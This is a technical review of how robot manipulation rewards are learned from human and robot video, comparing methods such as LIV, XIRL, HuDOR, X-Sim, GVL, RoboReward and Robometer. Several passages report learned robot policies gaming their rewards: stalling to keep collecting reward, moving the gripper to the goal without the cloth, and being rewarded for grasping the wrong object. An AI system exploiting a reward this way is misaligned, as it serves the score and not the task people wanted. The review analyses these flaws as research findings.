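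Planning with this version as the reward worked poorly. It succeeded 29.7% of the time on six tabletop tasks adapted from Meta-World, against 18.2% for the original CLIP. On five tasks in FrankaKitchen it succeeded 1.3% of the time, even though the planner could look ahead with the exact simulator and started each search by moving the gripper close to the right object. Planning with Value-Implicit Pre-training and goal images had succeeded about 30% of the time in the same simulator, though with different tasks and planner settings. Ma and colleagues blame the visual difference between real kitchens and the simulated one, which leaves the sentence's embedding far from those of the images it describes.

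Further training on data from the simulators raised LIV's success rate to 55.2% on the tabletop and 20.0% in the kitchen, better than LOReL on both. But that data included the test tasks, with 50 demonstrations of each kitchen task. The results therefore show that LIV can adapt to a new scene, but they don't show that it can score a new task.

LIV has the same trouble with the two cups that a goal image has. It compares the sentence with one image at a time, so cups 30 centimetres apart get the same score wherever they started.

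### Sentences and videos in the same test

Yang and colleagues compared the two kinds of description by rerunning the DVD test with *Adapt2Reward*, their language-based reward. They used DVD's three unseen tasks plus a fourth, pushing a cup from left to right. DVD took a human video as its goal, while LIV and Adapt2Reward took a sentence. The figures are average success rates in percent; random actions succeeded 15% of the time.

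| | Robot video only | With 3 human actions | With 6 | With 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVD | 19 | 28 | 32 | 40 |
| LIV | 28 | 36 | 39 | 39 |
| Adapt2Reward | 30 | 45 | 69 | 67 |

With nine human actions, DVD and LIV worked about equally well whether the task was specified by a video or a sentence. Human video helped all three methods, but for two of them, adding more again stopped helping at some point.

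Adapt2Reward's lead is probably due in large part to training on failed robot videos, which neither of the others used. It sorts the failed videos for each training task into three groups and learns a "failure prompt" for each group, a short list of numbers that goes in front of the task's text. Training moves a failed video's representation closer to that of the text with the matching prompt, and moves those of successful videos away from it. The model learns something like "close the drawer, but the gripper missed" without anyone writing that description. Adapt2Reward also starts from a larger video-and-language model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the failed videos. Without human video it did hardly better than LIV, which suggests that the failed videos were not much use on their own.

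### Scoring the whole attempt

Video-Language Critic combines a sentence describing the task with the video so far. Alakuijala and colleagues feed 12 frames from the attempt through CLIP's image network, then pass the results, in order, to a second network along with the sentence. The second network scores each point in the video based on the frames up to that point. In principle, this is enough to judge whether a robot has moved two cups apart.

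The loss again has two parts. The first raises the score of each video with its own caption relative to its score with other captions, and does the same for each caption across videos. Failed attempts have no caption and only serve as wrong answers. The second part uses the order of frames:

α · Σ max(0, S(first t frames) − S(first t + 1 frames))

This penalises any fall in the score during a successful video. If the scores are 2, 5, 4, 7, the penalty is α times 1, for the drop from 5 to 4. A pause isn't penalised if the score stays level, but a useful retreat is penalised unless its score is at least as high as before.

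To choose the design, Alakuijala and colleagues tested whether the model could pick, from several attempts with the same starting scene, the one that grasped the right object. Adding the ordering penalty raised accuracy from 80% to 88%. Having the second network process the sentence and frames together made a bigger difference. Without the penalty, accuracy fell from 80% to 60% when the model encoded them separately and then compared the results.

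One version of the reward was trained on 698,000 captioned robot episodes from Open X-Embodiment, and another on 40 of Meta-World's 50 simulated tasks, with about 1,600 successes and 1,300 failures. Neither version used human video. The method would allow it because it doesn't use actions, but Alakuijala and colleagues leave that for future work.

Video-Language Critic tested the second version on six of the ten remaining tasks, leaving out four that robots couldn't reliably solve with Meta-World's hand-written reward. Robots practised each task for as long as they would have needed to solve it with the hand-written reward. By then, they succeeded 72% of the time with the learned reward added to a sparse success reward, against 41% with the sparse reward alone. (The paper's text gives the difference as 34 points, but its table gives 31.) LOReL, retrained on the same 40 tasks, reached 59%,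 but the uncertainty on both figures is too large for Video-Language Critic's lead over it to be secure.

The sparse reward came from the simulator and had 50 times the weight of the learned one. A sentence describing a new task could therefore help the robot learn it faster, but the simulator still had to detect success. In a smaller test without the simulator's reward, the model had to pick the one successful attempt out of six at an unseen task. It was right 80% of the time on average, compared with 17% for guessing, though results for individual tasks ranged from 20% to 100%.

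The version trained on real robots was tested in a new simulator and, for the most part, on a new arm. Over 25 tasks, it raised average success from 58% to 63%, and all but one point of the gain came on the harder tasks. The gain is small, but the training videos looked very different from the simulator.

Robohub's *Teaching robot policies without new demonstrations* (2025) describes ReWiND, a later system that extends a similar approach. It trains a reward and a policy in advance, then uses both to learn a new task from an instruction, without demonstrations of that task.

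### How new were the new tasks?

DVD's robot training videos, as well as its encoder's earlier training, helped prepare it for the test tasks. In the videos, the robot opened the drawer it later had to close. On the real arm, the unseen task was a push from right to left, after training on pushes from left to right. Distinguishing a movement from its reverse is a reasonable test, but it requires much less generalization than going from drawers to towels.

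*Adapt2Reward* has the same weakness, since its starting model had also trained on Something-Something. Yang and colleagues ran a second test on 68 simulated tasks, where policies trained with their reward often matched or beat those trained with hand-written rewards. Only 12 of the tasks had robot videos in the training set, but the human videos covered every kind of action in Something-Something, so the reward had still been trained on human examples of the kinds of action in the other 56.

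LIV's own experiments contain no clear case of an unseen task. The version trained without robot data scored tasks such as opening a microwave and turning on a light, which the people filmed in the EPIC-KITCHENS videos almost certainly did. Yang and colleagues kept their four test tasks out of LIV's further training, but the EPIC-KITCHENS videos must also include plenty of drawers and taps.

Video-Language Critic separates training tasks from test tasks most clearly, because none of the reward's training videos showed the test tasks. The test tasks still used the same simulator and arm, and some closely resembled training tasks. Alakuijala and colleagues held out every fifth task in alphabetical order, so opening a tap was in the test set and closing the same tap was in the training set.

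## How can a reward learned from human hands apply to a robot?

A sentence or a video can specify the robot's task, but the reward function is still trained on footage of human hands. Researchers use the term "embodiment gap" for the differences between a person and a robot in body, appearance, viewpoint and possible motion. One way to deal with this gap is to train a network that gives a hand and a gripper similar embeddings at the same stage of a task. Another is to ignore the hand and gripper as far as possible and score what happens to the object.

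### What changes between a hand and a gripper

For *XIRL*, Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021) filmed people moving five pens into one cup and then into another, with bare hands and with six tools. The videos looked very different, even though the task was always the same. It took 10.8 seconds on average with one hand, 27.8 with tweezers and 38.1 with a pair of clamps. A hand can scoop up all the pens at once, while tweezers have to take them one by one.

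| Difference | Example | Effect on a reward computed from images |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Skin and a sleeve, or metal and cables | Any image that shows the arm is unlike the training images |
| Viewpoint | A camera on a moving head, or one fixed above a table | Every pixel changes, including the apparent size of objects |
| Speed | 10.8 seconds by hand, 38.1 with clamps | Frame counts learned from people no longer fit |
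| Grasp | Fingers wrap round a handle, or a gripper pinches it | Different parts of the object disappear from view |
| Reachable motion | All the pens at once, or one at a time | The robot passes through scenes that no human video contains |

Differences in appearance and viewpoint can distort the reward even if the robot copies the person perfectly. The lens matters too, because at the same distance a mug looks twice as large through a camera with twice the focal length. Li, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?*, found that human video helped a robot much more when they placed its camera so that objects looked about as large as in the human footage. They were training policies, but an image-based reward also has to handle differences in apparent size.

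Differences in speed between a person and a robot matter only if the reward depends on timing. Differences in grasp and reachable motion are a bigger problem for a policy that copies the person's movements than for a reward, because a robot that learns by trial and error can find its own movements. They still distort the reward if it is based partly on the shape or position of the hand.

A more human-looking robot hand doesn't necessarily help. *ImMimic* (2025) compared human movements with those of four robot hands on four tasks. On average, the movements of two simple grippers were closer to the human movements (distances of 0.065 and 0.066) than those of two hands with several fingers (0.075 and 0.078).

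### Matching stages across bodies

Cross-embodiment Inverse Reinforcement Learning (XIRL), developed by Zakka and colleagues, learns from videos of different bodies doing the same task. It trains with temporal cycle-consistency, a method Dwibedi and colleagues had developed for aligning videos. Nobody has to label the bodies or mark which frames correspond.

The network turns each frame into a short list of numbers. Take frame t of one video, with embedding u_t, and a second video whose frames have embeddings v₀, v₁ and so on. Training first finds the point in the second video that best matches u_t, as a weighted average:

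ṽ = Σ α_k v_k, where α_k is proportional to exp(−‖u_t − v_k‖²)

It then goes back from ṽ to the first video and works out which frame it would land on:

μ = Σ β_k k, where β_k is proportional to exp(−‖ṽ − u_k‖²)

The loss is (μ − t)², so the network does well when the round trip ends at the frame where it began.

Suppose a video has three frames, numbered 0 to 2, which show a drawer open, half shut and shut. If the network gives the open and shut drawers the same embedding, the trip back from any point is equally likely to end at frame 0 or frame 2. The average μ is then 1, and the loss for each of those two frames is 1. If the three frames have well-separated embeddings and the second video passes through the same stages, the loss is close to zero. The network therefore has to learn features that distinguish the stages of the task and also appear in the other video, so the colour of the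 hand doesn't help.

Unlike the regression of Alakuijala and colleagues, this loss doesn't require a slow video and a fast one to have the same number of frames left at the same stage, but it does assume that both go through the same stages. That assumption is only partly true for the pens, because a video of a hand scooping up all five has no frame with two pens in the cup and three on the table.

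After training, the goal g is the average embedding of the last frames of all the videos, and the reward is

r = −‖φ(o) − g‖² / κ

where κ is a scaling constant. The robot doesn't have to keep pace with any particular video, as it did in Sermanet and colleagues' pouring experiment.

### New bodies in a flat world

Zakka and colleagues tested the idea in a two-dimensional simulation where an agent sweeps three blocks into a target zone. The agent could have any of four bodies: a short, medium or long stick, or a round body with two gripping arms. They had 1,000 recordings of each body completing the task, and the gripper's recordings lasted on average more than twice as long as the long stick's.

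They trained the reward on three bodies and used it to teach the fourth, holding out each body in turn. All four learned faster this way than with the other learned rewards, which included a single-camera time-contrastive network and a classifier trained to recognise final frames. They also learned at least as fast as with the simulator's own reward, which counted the blocks in the zone. This is good evidence that the reward transfers between bodies, though the medium stick was an easier test than the gripper because the reward had been trained on both a shorter and a longer stick.

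That experiment involved no humans, but in another, the reward was trained only on real videos of people pushing an object. A simulated robot arm then used this reward to learn to push a puck. It learned faster than with a sparse reward or with RLV, an earlier method that needs people to pair human and robot frames by hand. However, Zakka and colleagues took RLV's results from the earlier paper, which used a different implementation of the learning algorithm.

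XIRL includes no experiments in which a real robot learns from its reward. For the pens, it only plots the reward. When a person left the pens in the first cup, the reward reached about half the level of a full success, as one would hope.

XIRL also needs a new reward for every task, because its training videos must all show the same task done successfully. A reward trained on sweeping blocks can generalise to new bodies, but it cannot score hanging up a towel.

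### From pixels to boxes

In *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos*, Kumar, Zamora and colleagues (2022) found that XIRL performed much worse when the videos looked different from the robot's surroundings. Their method, GraphIRL, keeps the cycle-consistency loss but doesn't give the network pixels. Instead, a detector draws a box around each object, and the network receives only the corners of the boxes and the distances between the boxes' centres. A wooden table or a red sleeve can't affect its output because neither appears in its input.

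They trained rewards on real videos of people reaching, pushing and putting a peg in a box. Simulated robots learned policies from these rewards without any success signal from the simulator, and the policies then ran on a real arm. On the real pushing task, these policies did better than ones trained with a hand-written reward.

A pixel-based reward can score failures above successes when the colours of a scene change. *GORDON* (Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues, 2026) scored successful and failed attempts at putting shoes in a box, then divided the average total reward for the successes by the average for the failures. All the rewards were negative, so a ratio below 1 means that successes scored better. The ratio for XIRL, which is pixel-based, was 0.90 in the original colours and 1.76 after the colours changed. GraphIRL's ratio stayed at 0.79.

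The test somewhat favoured the object-based method because the boxes came directly from the simulator. The new colours could not affect them, whereas a real detector might have missed a repainted shoe. The demonstrations were also recordings of simulated robots, not people.

A reward that ranks attempts correctly may still be too vague for a robot to finish a task. Protopapa and colleagues built a reward from objects and left the robot out of the input. With distance to the goal as the only reward, robots opened the shoebox 86% of the time but placed the first shoe only 2.5% of the time. Adding a bonus from a classifier trained to recognise the end of each stage raised the success rate for placing the first shoe to 99%.

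### Following an object in one video

If the object is what matters, a robot can try to reproduce the object's path directly. *Bridging the Human to Robot Dexterity Gap through Object-Oriented Rewards* (Guzey, Dai and colleagues, 2024) presents HuDOR, a method that does this with a four-fingered robot hand and a single video of a person for each task.

A person types a short description, such as "orange card", and existing vision models find the object in the first frame and track a set of points on it. Let δ_t be the average displacement of these points since the start. The reward at step t is minus the difference between the robot's video and the person's:

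r_t = −‖δ_t(robot) − δ_t(human)‖

The reward depends only on how far the card has moved in each video, so the fingers don't affect it. If the card has moved 40 pixels to the right in the person's video and 25 in the robot's, the reward is −15.

The formula compares the two videos moment by moment, so a robot that does everything correctly but late still loses reward. HuDOR limits this problem by starting from a replay of the person's fingertip positions, which a virtual-reality headset recorded. Reinforcement learning then adds corrections to the replay. For the task of opening a music box, Guzey and colleagues also measured the object's rotation. They scored only the last five frames of that task, which makes timing less important.

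After at most an hour of practice per task, the robot hand picked up a piece of bread in 8 of 10 attempts, slid and lifted a card in 7, and opened the music box in 6. The best of three imitation methods without practice succeeded 3 times with the bread and never with the card or the music box. In a fourth task, sliding a sheet of paper, HuDOR moved the paper 17.3 centimetres, compared with 12 for the best imitation method.

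Practice accounts for much of that difference, so the comparison with other rewards is more informative. A reward that matched whole images did about as well as HuDOR on the paper task, where the paper filled much of the picture. It failed on the music box task, where the camera had to be close and the robot's hand looked very different from the person's. Matching individual points also did worse than HuDOR, because the tenth point on the person's card might be in a different place from the tenth point on the robot's.

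HuDOR needs a video shot in the robot's own scene, and a person has to choose which finger movements the robot may adjust. In the card task, these were thumb movements in two directions.

### Rebuilding the scene in a simulator

Dan, Kedia and colleagues (2025), in *X-Sim*, follow the object in three dimensions. They scan the scene and each object with a camera, rebuild them in a simulator, and track the object's position and rotation through a video that includes depth. A simulated robot then learns to move the object through a series of waypoints taken from the video. Apart from some smaller terms, the reward for the object is

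r = [1 − tanh(a · distance)] + [1 − tanh(b · angle)] + 2i

Here a and b are scaling constants and i is the number of the current waypoint. Each bracket is 1 when the object is exactly in place and approaches 0 when it is far off. When the robot reaches a waypoint, the target jumps to the next one. The two brackets may then fall, but by less than 2 in total, while the last term rises by 2. Reaching a waypoint therefore never lowers the reward, and the robot can take any amount of time to get there.

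This reward depends on the position of the simulated object, so appearance and viewpoint don't affect it. Both matter once the policy has to work from a real camera. Dan and colleagues therefore record 500 simulated successes per task, varying the camera position and lighting, and train an image-based policy to imitate them.

The learned reward was tested on a real arm in five tasks, with ten attempts each. Average progress, including partial completion, was more than 30% higher than with two methods that copied the person's hand movements. One of those methods did well in the kitchen tasks, where a robot could do roughly what the person did, but badly in the tabletop tasks, where the arm couldn't make the person's movements. This is the clearest example here of a reward helping a robot do a task when it can't copy the person's movements.

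On a task with a mustard bottle, one minute of human video led to a 90% success rate, while ten minutes of robot demonstrations led to 70%. The one minute doesn't include scanning, which took up to two minutes for the scene and one per object, or the time to train in simulation.

X-Sim can handle only rigid objects scanned in advance, which rules out towels and most internet video. It also uses default values for mass and friction, though a full bottle and an empty one behave differently when pushed.

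### Predicting the object's next movement

HuDOR and X-Sim need a video filmed for the purpose. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (Verghese and Atkeson, 2026) instead uses the existing datasets Ego4D and EPIC-KITCHENS. Its network predicts how the objects in a scene would move next if a person were doing the task. The robot gets a reward when the objects move that way.

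Making a reward for opening a microwave starts with collecting clips whose labels match the task. Existing vision models then find the microwave in each clip and track its outline, called the object mask. Another model, CoTracker3, tracks a 32 × 32 grid of points spread across the image, and the mask shows which of them lie on the microwave.

When a person wearing a head-mounted camera looks around, the whole scene seems to shift. To correct for this, Verghese and Atkeson subtract the average movement of the background points between two frames from the movement of the object points. They also drop frames in which almost nothing moves, which removes many of the pauses that distort time labels.

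The predictor F is a network with 560 million parameters. Its inputs are the current image and the one before it, the positions P_t of the points, and the fraction t/T of the clip that has passed. It predicts where the points will be in the next frame, and training minimises

‖F(o_t, P_t, t/T) − P_{t+1}‖²

After the robot attempts the task, the same vision models track the points in its video. For each point, let p be the predicted movement from one frame to the next and q the observed movement. The reward for the step is

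r = Σ max( p·q / (‖p‖‖q‖), 0 )

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two movements. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The max replaces negative values with 0.

Suppose the network predicts that a point on the door will move by (3, 0), three pixels to the right, but the point moves diagonally by (2, 2). Then p·q = 3 × 2 + 0 × 2 = 6, the lengths are 3 and 2.83, and the cosine is 6/8.49 = 0.71. If the point moves by (−2, 0) instead, the cosine is −1 and the reward is 0.

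The formula adds up these values over all the points, but the paper's appendix gives the reward's range as 0 to 1, so the program presumably takes an average. The appendix also reports that, with this range, the robot learned to keep fiddling with the object, because completing the task ended the attempt and stopped the reward. Verghese and Atkeson therefore subtracted 1 from every reward. A step in the predicted direction now gets 0 and a useless one gets −1, so the robot no longer gains by delaying. Subtracting a constant can change the best policy whenever the robot's behaviour affects how long an attempt lasts.

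With Value-Implicit Pre-training, any mistake in judging how close the robot's scene is to the goal directly affects the score. The motion predictor, by contrast, only has to get the direction of the next movement right, and the robot then learns the long-term value of each state from its own practice.

### An hour of practice

In both simulation and reality, the robot began with a policy that imitated a few demonstrations (20 in simulation and 10 on the real arm). Verghese and Atkeson froze this policy and trained a second one that added small corrections to its actions.

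The simulated tests covered two tasks in FrankaKitchen, with eight training runs for each reward. For opening a cabinet, the motion-prediction reward, Value-Implicit Pre-training and a hand-written dense reward worked about equally well. For opening a microwave, the motion-prediction reward clearly beat Value-Implicit Pre-training and nearly matched the hand-written reward. The plots show only the best result so far at each point.

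Verghese and Atkeson also trained a predictor without object masks, so it had to predict the movement of everything in view. Its rewards were noisier and the robot learned the microwave task more slowly, which suggests that leaving out the rest of the scene helps.

The real robot arm made 100 practice attempts per task, which took 60 to 90 minutes. Training was repeated three times with each reward, and every resulting policy was tested 20 times.

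| Success rate | Before practice | After practice with motion prediction | After practice with Value-Implicit Pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open microwave | 45% | 77% | 23% |
| Fold cloth | 45% | 73% | 8% |
| Wipe counter | 40% | 57% | 22% |

Ma and colleagues had used Value-Implicit Pre-training on a real arm only to reweight recordings. Here the arm practised with it and got worse at all three tasks. In one run, the robot was supposed to pick up a corner of the cloth and carry it to the opposite corner. Instead, it moved its gripper straight to the opposite corner, where the gripper was in the goal image, without picking up the cloth.

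In a failed attempt to open the microwave, the gripper missed the handle and pulled back anyway. Value-Implicit Pre-training still gave this some reward, while the motion-prediction reward gave none because the door hadn't moved. The motion-prediction reward is much better suited to practice, when a robot often makes the right movements without completing the task.

The comparison isn't quite even, because Value-Implicit Pre-training is one network for all tasks, whereas each motion predictor learned from videos of its specific task. The improvement at wiping the counter, from 40% to 57%, is also small given that the 40% comes from only 20 attempts. Verghese and Atkeson say training was unstable on this task with both rewards, and they blame the initial policy.

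A test where the real arm also practised with a plain success signal would have been useful. In these tests, ending an attempt when the robot completed the task stopped the negative rewards, which already gave the robot some information about success.

### What object motion leaves out

An object doesn't move until something touches it, so the motion-prediction reward and HuDOR's main reward offer no guidance while the robot is still reaching for it. All three methods get the robot to the object by other means. HuDOR replays the person's fingertip path, X-Sim adds a reward for approaching the object, and Verghese and Atkeson start from robot demonstrations. The embodiment gap is therefore smaller for these rewards partly because other parts of each method handle the reach and the grasp.

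Tracking errors directly affect the reward. Wang and colleagues list hidden objects, uncertain depth and camera motion as sources of error when reconstructing movements from first-person video. *EgoEngine* (2026), which also rewards a simulated robot for following an object's path, reports reconstruction, tracking and calibration errors in the paths it extracts from human video.

The cosine is especially sensitive to small errors because it ignores distance. A point that moves a tenth of a pixel in the predicted direction gets the same reward as one that moves ten pixels. If the tracker made the points on a motionless door jitter in random directions, the formula would give them an average reward of 1/π, or about 0.32. The attempt that missed the handle got no reward, so this evidently didn't happen there, but the published formula doesn't require a minimum movement, which would prevent it.

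A robot gets the same reward for moving backwards as for standing still. After the subtraction, the robot described earlier, which keeps pushing a drawer in and pulling it out, gets 0 for each push and −1 for each pull, an average of −0.5 per step. A robot that stands still gets −1 per step, so moving the drawer back and forth scores better than doing nothing. Potential-based shaping would have prevented this. Finishing the task still scores better than either, because it ends the attempt.

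Object motion is also only an indirect sign of force. A towel can follow the same path across a counter whether the robot presses down or barely touches the surface, but only pressing down removes a stain. A simulator can measure the force. *EgoAERO* (2026) adds a reward based on the contact force at each finger that should be touching the object, but the force comes from the simulated robot hand, not from the video of the person.

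The biggest limitation for a general-purpose reward is that each predictor works for only one task. Verghese and Atkeson chose their two simulated tasks because Ego4D and EPIC-KITCHENS contain many examples of them. To reward a robot for hanging up a towel, someone would have to find enough clips of people doing it and train a new predictor, which takes 12 to 48 hours on two graphics cards. The tests show transfer from people to a robot, and from many kitchens to one, but they don't include any task that was missing from the predictor's training videos. Verghese and Atkeson suggest a single predictor that takes a sentence describing the task as input, but they haven't built one.

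## What does human video add to large vision-language reward models?

Since late 2024, many researchers have built a single reward on a vision-language model (VLM) instead of training a separate predictor for every task as Verghese and Atkeson do. The VLM has already learned from enormous amounts of images and text. The reward takes a video of the robot and an instruction as input.

The value of human video is harder to measure for a VLM because its earlier training probably included many examples of people doing chores. Value-Implicit Pre-training, by contrast, learned its reward from human video alone. Human video added to a VLM later is useful only if it teaches the model something that neither its earlier training nor robot recordings did.

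### Scoring frames in the wrong order

The simplest way to use a VLM is to ask it how far the robot has got with its task. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) does this with Generative Value Learning (GVL), which involves no training. The prompt contains an instruction and 30 frames from a video, and the model gives a completion percentage for each frame. Most of the tests used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

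When the frames were in order, the model tended to give steadily rising percentages whether or not the robot succeeded. GVL therefore shuffles them, so that the model has to base each estimate on the frame's content. Only the first frame stays in place, labelled 0% complete. Without it, the model often couldn't determine which way the video ran, since a drawer closing looks like a drawer opening in reverse.

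To measure the results on many robots without training a policy for each, Ma and colleagues introduced value-order correlation (VOC). This is the rank correlation between the predicted scores and the true order of the frames, and it runs from −1 to 1. Suppose four frames of a successful video get scores of 0, 40, 30 and 100. Their ranks are 1, 3, 2 and 4, so the second and third frames are each one place out. The usual formula for rank correlation gives

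VOC = 1 − 6(0² + 1² + 1² + 0²) / (4 × (4² − 1)) = 0.8

VOC measures only the order of the scores, so scores of 10, 11, 12 and 13 would get a perfect 1, even though they suggest that the robot had barely started. It makes sense as a target only for successful videos in which each moment is closer to the goal than the last. Ma and colleagues note that it is poorly suited to repetitive tasks such as wiping and stirring.

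GVL's model generates its answers one after another, with the earlier ones in its context, which helps keep them consistent. On videos from the robot dataset RT-1, the average VOC was 0.74, compared with −0.08 when the researchers asked about each frame separately.

On 1,000 videos from 50 robot datasets, most of GVL's VOC scores were clearly positive. LIV, which had learned from captioned human video, ordered the frames more or less at random when the goal was a sentence, but did only slightly worse than GVL when the goal was an image. On 250 harder tasks for a two-armed robot, such as hanging up a T-shirt, GVL's median VOC was only 0.12. It rose to 0.37 when the prompt included one scored video of the robot doing the same task.

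Human video can provide that example too. Ma and colleagues filmed people doing some of the two-armed robot's tasks and put one such video in the prompt, with its frames shuffled and labeled with the correct scores. This improved GVL's scores for the robot over having no example. An example from a different task also helped, though less than one from the same task, so part of the benefit may come from showing the model what kind of answer to give.

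GVL was less convincing as a training signal for real robots. Ma and colleagues used it to weight the actions in recorded demonstrations, much as they had with Value-Implicit Pre-training. Over seven tasks with ten attempts each, the robot scored 40.2 out of 70 with the weights and 37.5 without, counting partial credit. The weights helped on four tasks but hurt on the two with the lowest VOC, opening a drawer and removing gears. The overhead camera didn't show those two clearly enough to judge progress.

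### Turning successes into failures

A VLM can learn to judge robots better from scored robot videos, but most robot recordings show successes. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) therefore creates examples of failure from recordings of successes. Its training set combines recordings from Open X-Embodiment with robot attempts from RoboArena, a project in which people test and score robot policies, and contains no human video.

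The reward is a single grade for the whole attempt:

| Grade | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | No relevant change |
| 2 | A small change towards the goal |
| 3 | Good progress, but major requirements not met |
| 4 | One minor requirement not met |
| 5 | Everything done |

Lee and colleagues chose this five-grade scale after a test on three simulated tasks. Robots learned almost as fast from a learned progress score as from the simulator's success signal, and noticeably more slowly from a learned yes-or-no score. Five grades worked about as well as a continuous scale and are easier for people to assign consistently.

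The first way to make a failure example is to keep the video and change the instruction. A VLM describes a successful video in detail, a language model proposes instructions for which the video would show failure or only partial progress, and a further check removes bad examples. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as partial progress if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and as no progress if the instruction is to clean the pot. The second way is to keep the instruction and cut the video off before the pepper reaches the pot.

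This produced 45,072 scored training examples. Lee and colleagues used them to train the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, an open-weight VLM. They tested 22 models on 2,831 other examples whose grades a person had checked. The larger RoboReward model was off by 0.67 grades on average, compared with 0.89 for the same VLM without this training. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini was off by 0.69, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained specifically to reason about robots, was off by 0.91.

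Without the made-up failures, the smaller model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45, but its error on RoboArena, where the failures are real, stayed at about 0.80. Lee and colleagues attribute this to coverage, since RoboArena has only one kind of robot and the made-up failures come from many. That is plausible, but the test's failures on other robots were also made by relabelling or shortening successes, so the benchmark can't measure how much the method helps with real failures on those robots.

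They also tested the reward on a real robot arm, which practised two tasks in settings absent from the training data. The arm started with a policy trained on the Bridge dataset. The learning method left that policy unchanged and learned which random noise to feed into it, because different noise produces different movements. In one condition, a person marked each attempt as a success or failure. The table gives success rates over 20 attempts after practice.

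| Source of the reward | Put toy monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No practice | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward was clearly more useful than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which matches their order by accuracy on the benchmark. The person's scores led to the best results, but with 20 attempts per task, their lead over RoboReward could be partly luck.

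The evidence on unseen tasks is weaker than it looks. Lee and colleagues kept the task descriptions in the training and test sets separate, but differently worded descriptions can mean the same thing. The wording of the instruction in the real-robot test, "Pull the drawer out", may well be new, but Open X-Embodiment includes robots opening other drawers.

### Rewinding a video

ReWiND, a system that learns new tasks from instructions, creates examples of failure differently, by playing a successful video partway forwards and then backwards so that the robot seems to undo its work. If the video plays to 60% and then back to 30%, the target progress score rises to 0.6 and then falls to 0.3. TimeRewarder also uses reversed video, but it compares two frames at a time, while ReWiND's network processes a whole sequence in which the robot makes progress and then loses it.

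Lee and colleagues object that rewinding ignores what the video shows. In a video of someone wiping a counter, for example, a stroke to the left played backwards looks like a stroke to the right. That stroke would be just as useful, but it would be labelled as undoing the work.

Despite this flaw, rewinding can be very useful. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on several kinds of artificial and real failures, then removed one kind at a time. Removing rewound videos hurt the model most, reducing the average gap between the final scores of successful and failed attempts from 0.32 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

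### A million recordings, compared in pairs

Robometer's main idea is to learn from unscored real failures by comparing them with successful attempts at the same task. Elapsed time can provide progress labels for a successful video, as in most of the methods so far, but not for a failed one, since the robot may have done half the task and then dropped everything. The comparison needs no score for either attempt, because it is usually safe to assume that the failed one is worse.

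Liang and colleagues built the model on the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. It receives an instruction and two videos, each cut down to eight frames so that length doesn't give away which is better. Training minimises the sum of three losses:

L = L_progress + L_preference + L_success

The first loss trains the model to predict the progress at each frame of the first video, as long as the progress label is reliable. The model receives only the frames up to that point, so it can also score a robot that is still working. The second loss trains it to predict which of the two videos shows the instruction being carried out better. The third trains it to predict whether the task is finished at each frame.

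Some of the video pairs show a good and a bad attempt at the same task. Others show two different tasks, and the video that doesn't match the instruction is ranked lower and given a progress target of zero. The rest pair a video with a rewound version of itself.

The researchers also accounted for idle time at the end of recordings. Alakuijala and colleagues had noticed that people in human clips often idle after finishing a task, and robot operators do the same. For each dataset, someone spent about two minutes watching ten recordings and marking when the task was done, and the team adjusted the progress labels to match.

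The full training set has 1,059,370 recordings and 21 kinds of robot. For testing, Liang and colleagues used new recordings made at three institutions, including some of robots absent from the training set. They measured VOC, computed here as a linear correlation instead of a rank correlation. They also used Kendall's tau to measure how well the final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the number of pairs, so a model that gets two of three pairs right and one wrong scores 0.33.

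| Training | VOC | Ranking of attempts | Gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, but no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

VOC hardly changed, while the ranking score doubled. A model can therefore order the frames of successful videos almost perfectly and still be bad at telling success from failure, the ability a robot needs far more when it practises.

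Liang and colleagues then had a real robot arm practise putting a bowl on a table, using the same noise-based learning method as Lee and colleagues. Robometer provided the reward and detected when each attempt had succeeded, so people only reset the scene. After about 40 minutes, the success rate rose from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% with the smaller RoboReward model in its place. In a two-stage task, putting corn in a pot and then putting the lid on, Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%.

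RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt and rewarded the mistake. However, the comparison favours Robometer, because Lee and colleagues designed RoboReward to grade finished attempts and here it had to score attempts in progress.

The clearest test on unseen tasks was in simulation. Liang and colleagues trained a version of Robometer on four sets of tasks from LIBERO, a robot benchmark, and tested it on a fifth. The model ranked successes above failures with a Kendall's tau of 0.92. Using its reward, simulated robots then learned two of the new tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave, two to four times as efficiently as with a sparse reward. The model's robot training had not included these tasks but had used the same simulator.

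### How much human video goes in?

Robometer's training set includes 37,030 clips from EPIC-KITCHENS, about 3.5% of the total. Another 35,902 recordings come from datasets that pair people with robots doing the same tasks, so human video makes up less than 7% of the training set.

Liang and colleagues used the kitchen clips only for training on comparisons, because they considered the clips' captions and end times too unreliable for progress labels. The clips don't come with matching failures, so the comparisons must involve either two different tasks or a rewound video. These comparisons can teach the model to match actions to instructions and to notice when a person's work is being undone, but not to recognise a real human mistake.

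Early in the project, Liang and colleagues found that a model trained only on EPIC-KITCHENS was somewhat useful for scoring robots, while one trained only on EgoDex was not. They suspect that EPIC-KITCHENS helped because its kitchens are varied and cluttered. EgoDex has several times as many hours of video, but people filmed it at tables, so variety may matter more than volume. However, they give no figures for this comparison, and none of their ablations removes human video from the finished model, Robometer, so how much human video contributes to it is unknown.

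| Model | Human video | What the model learns from it |
|---|---|---|
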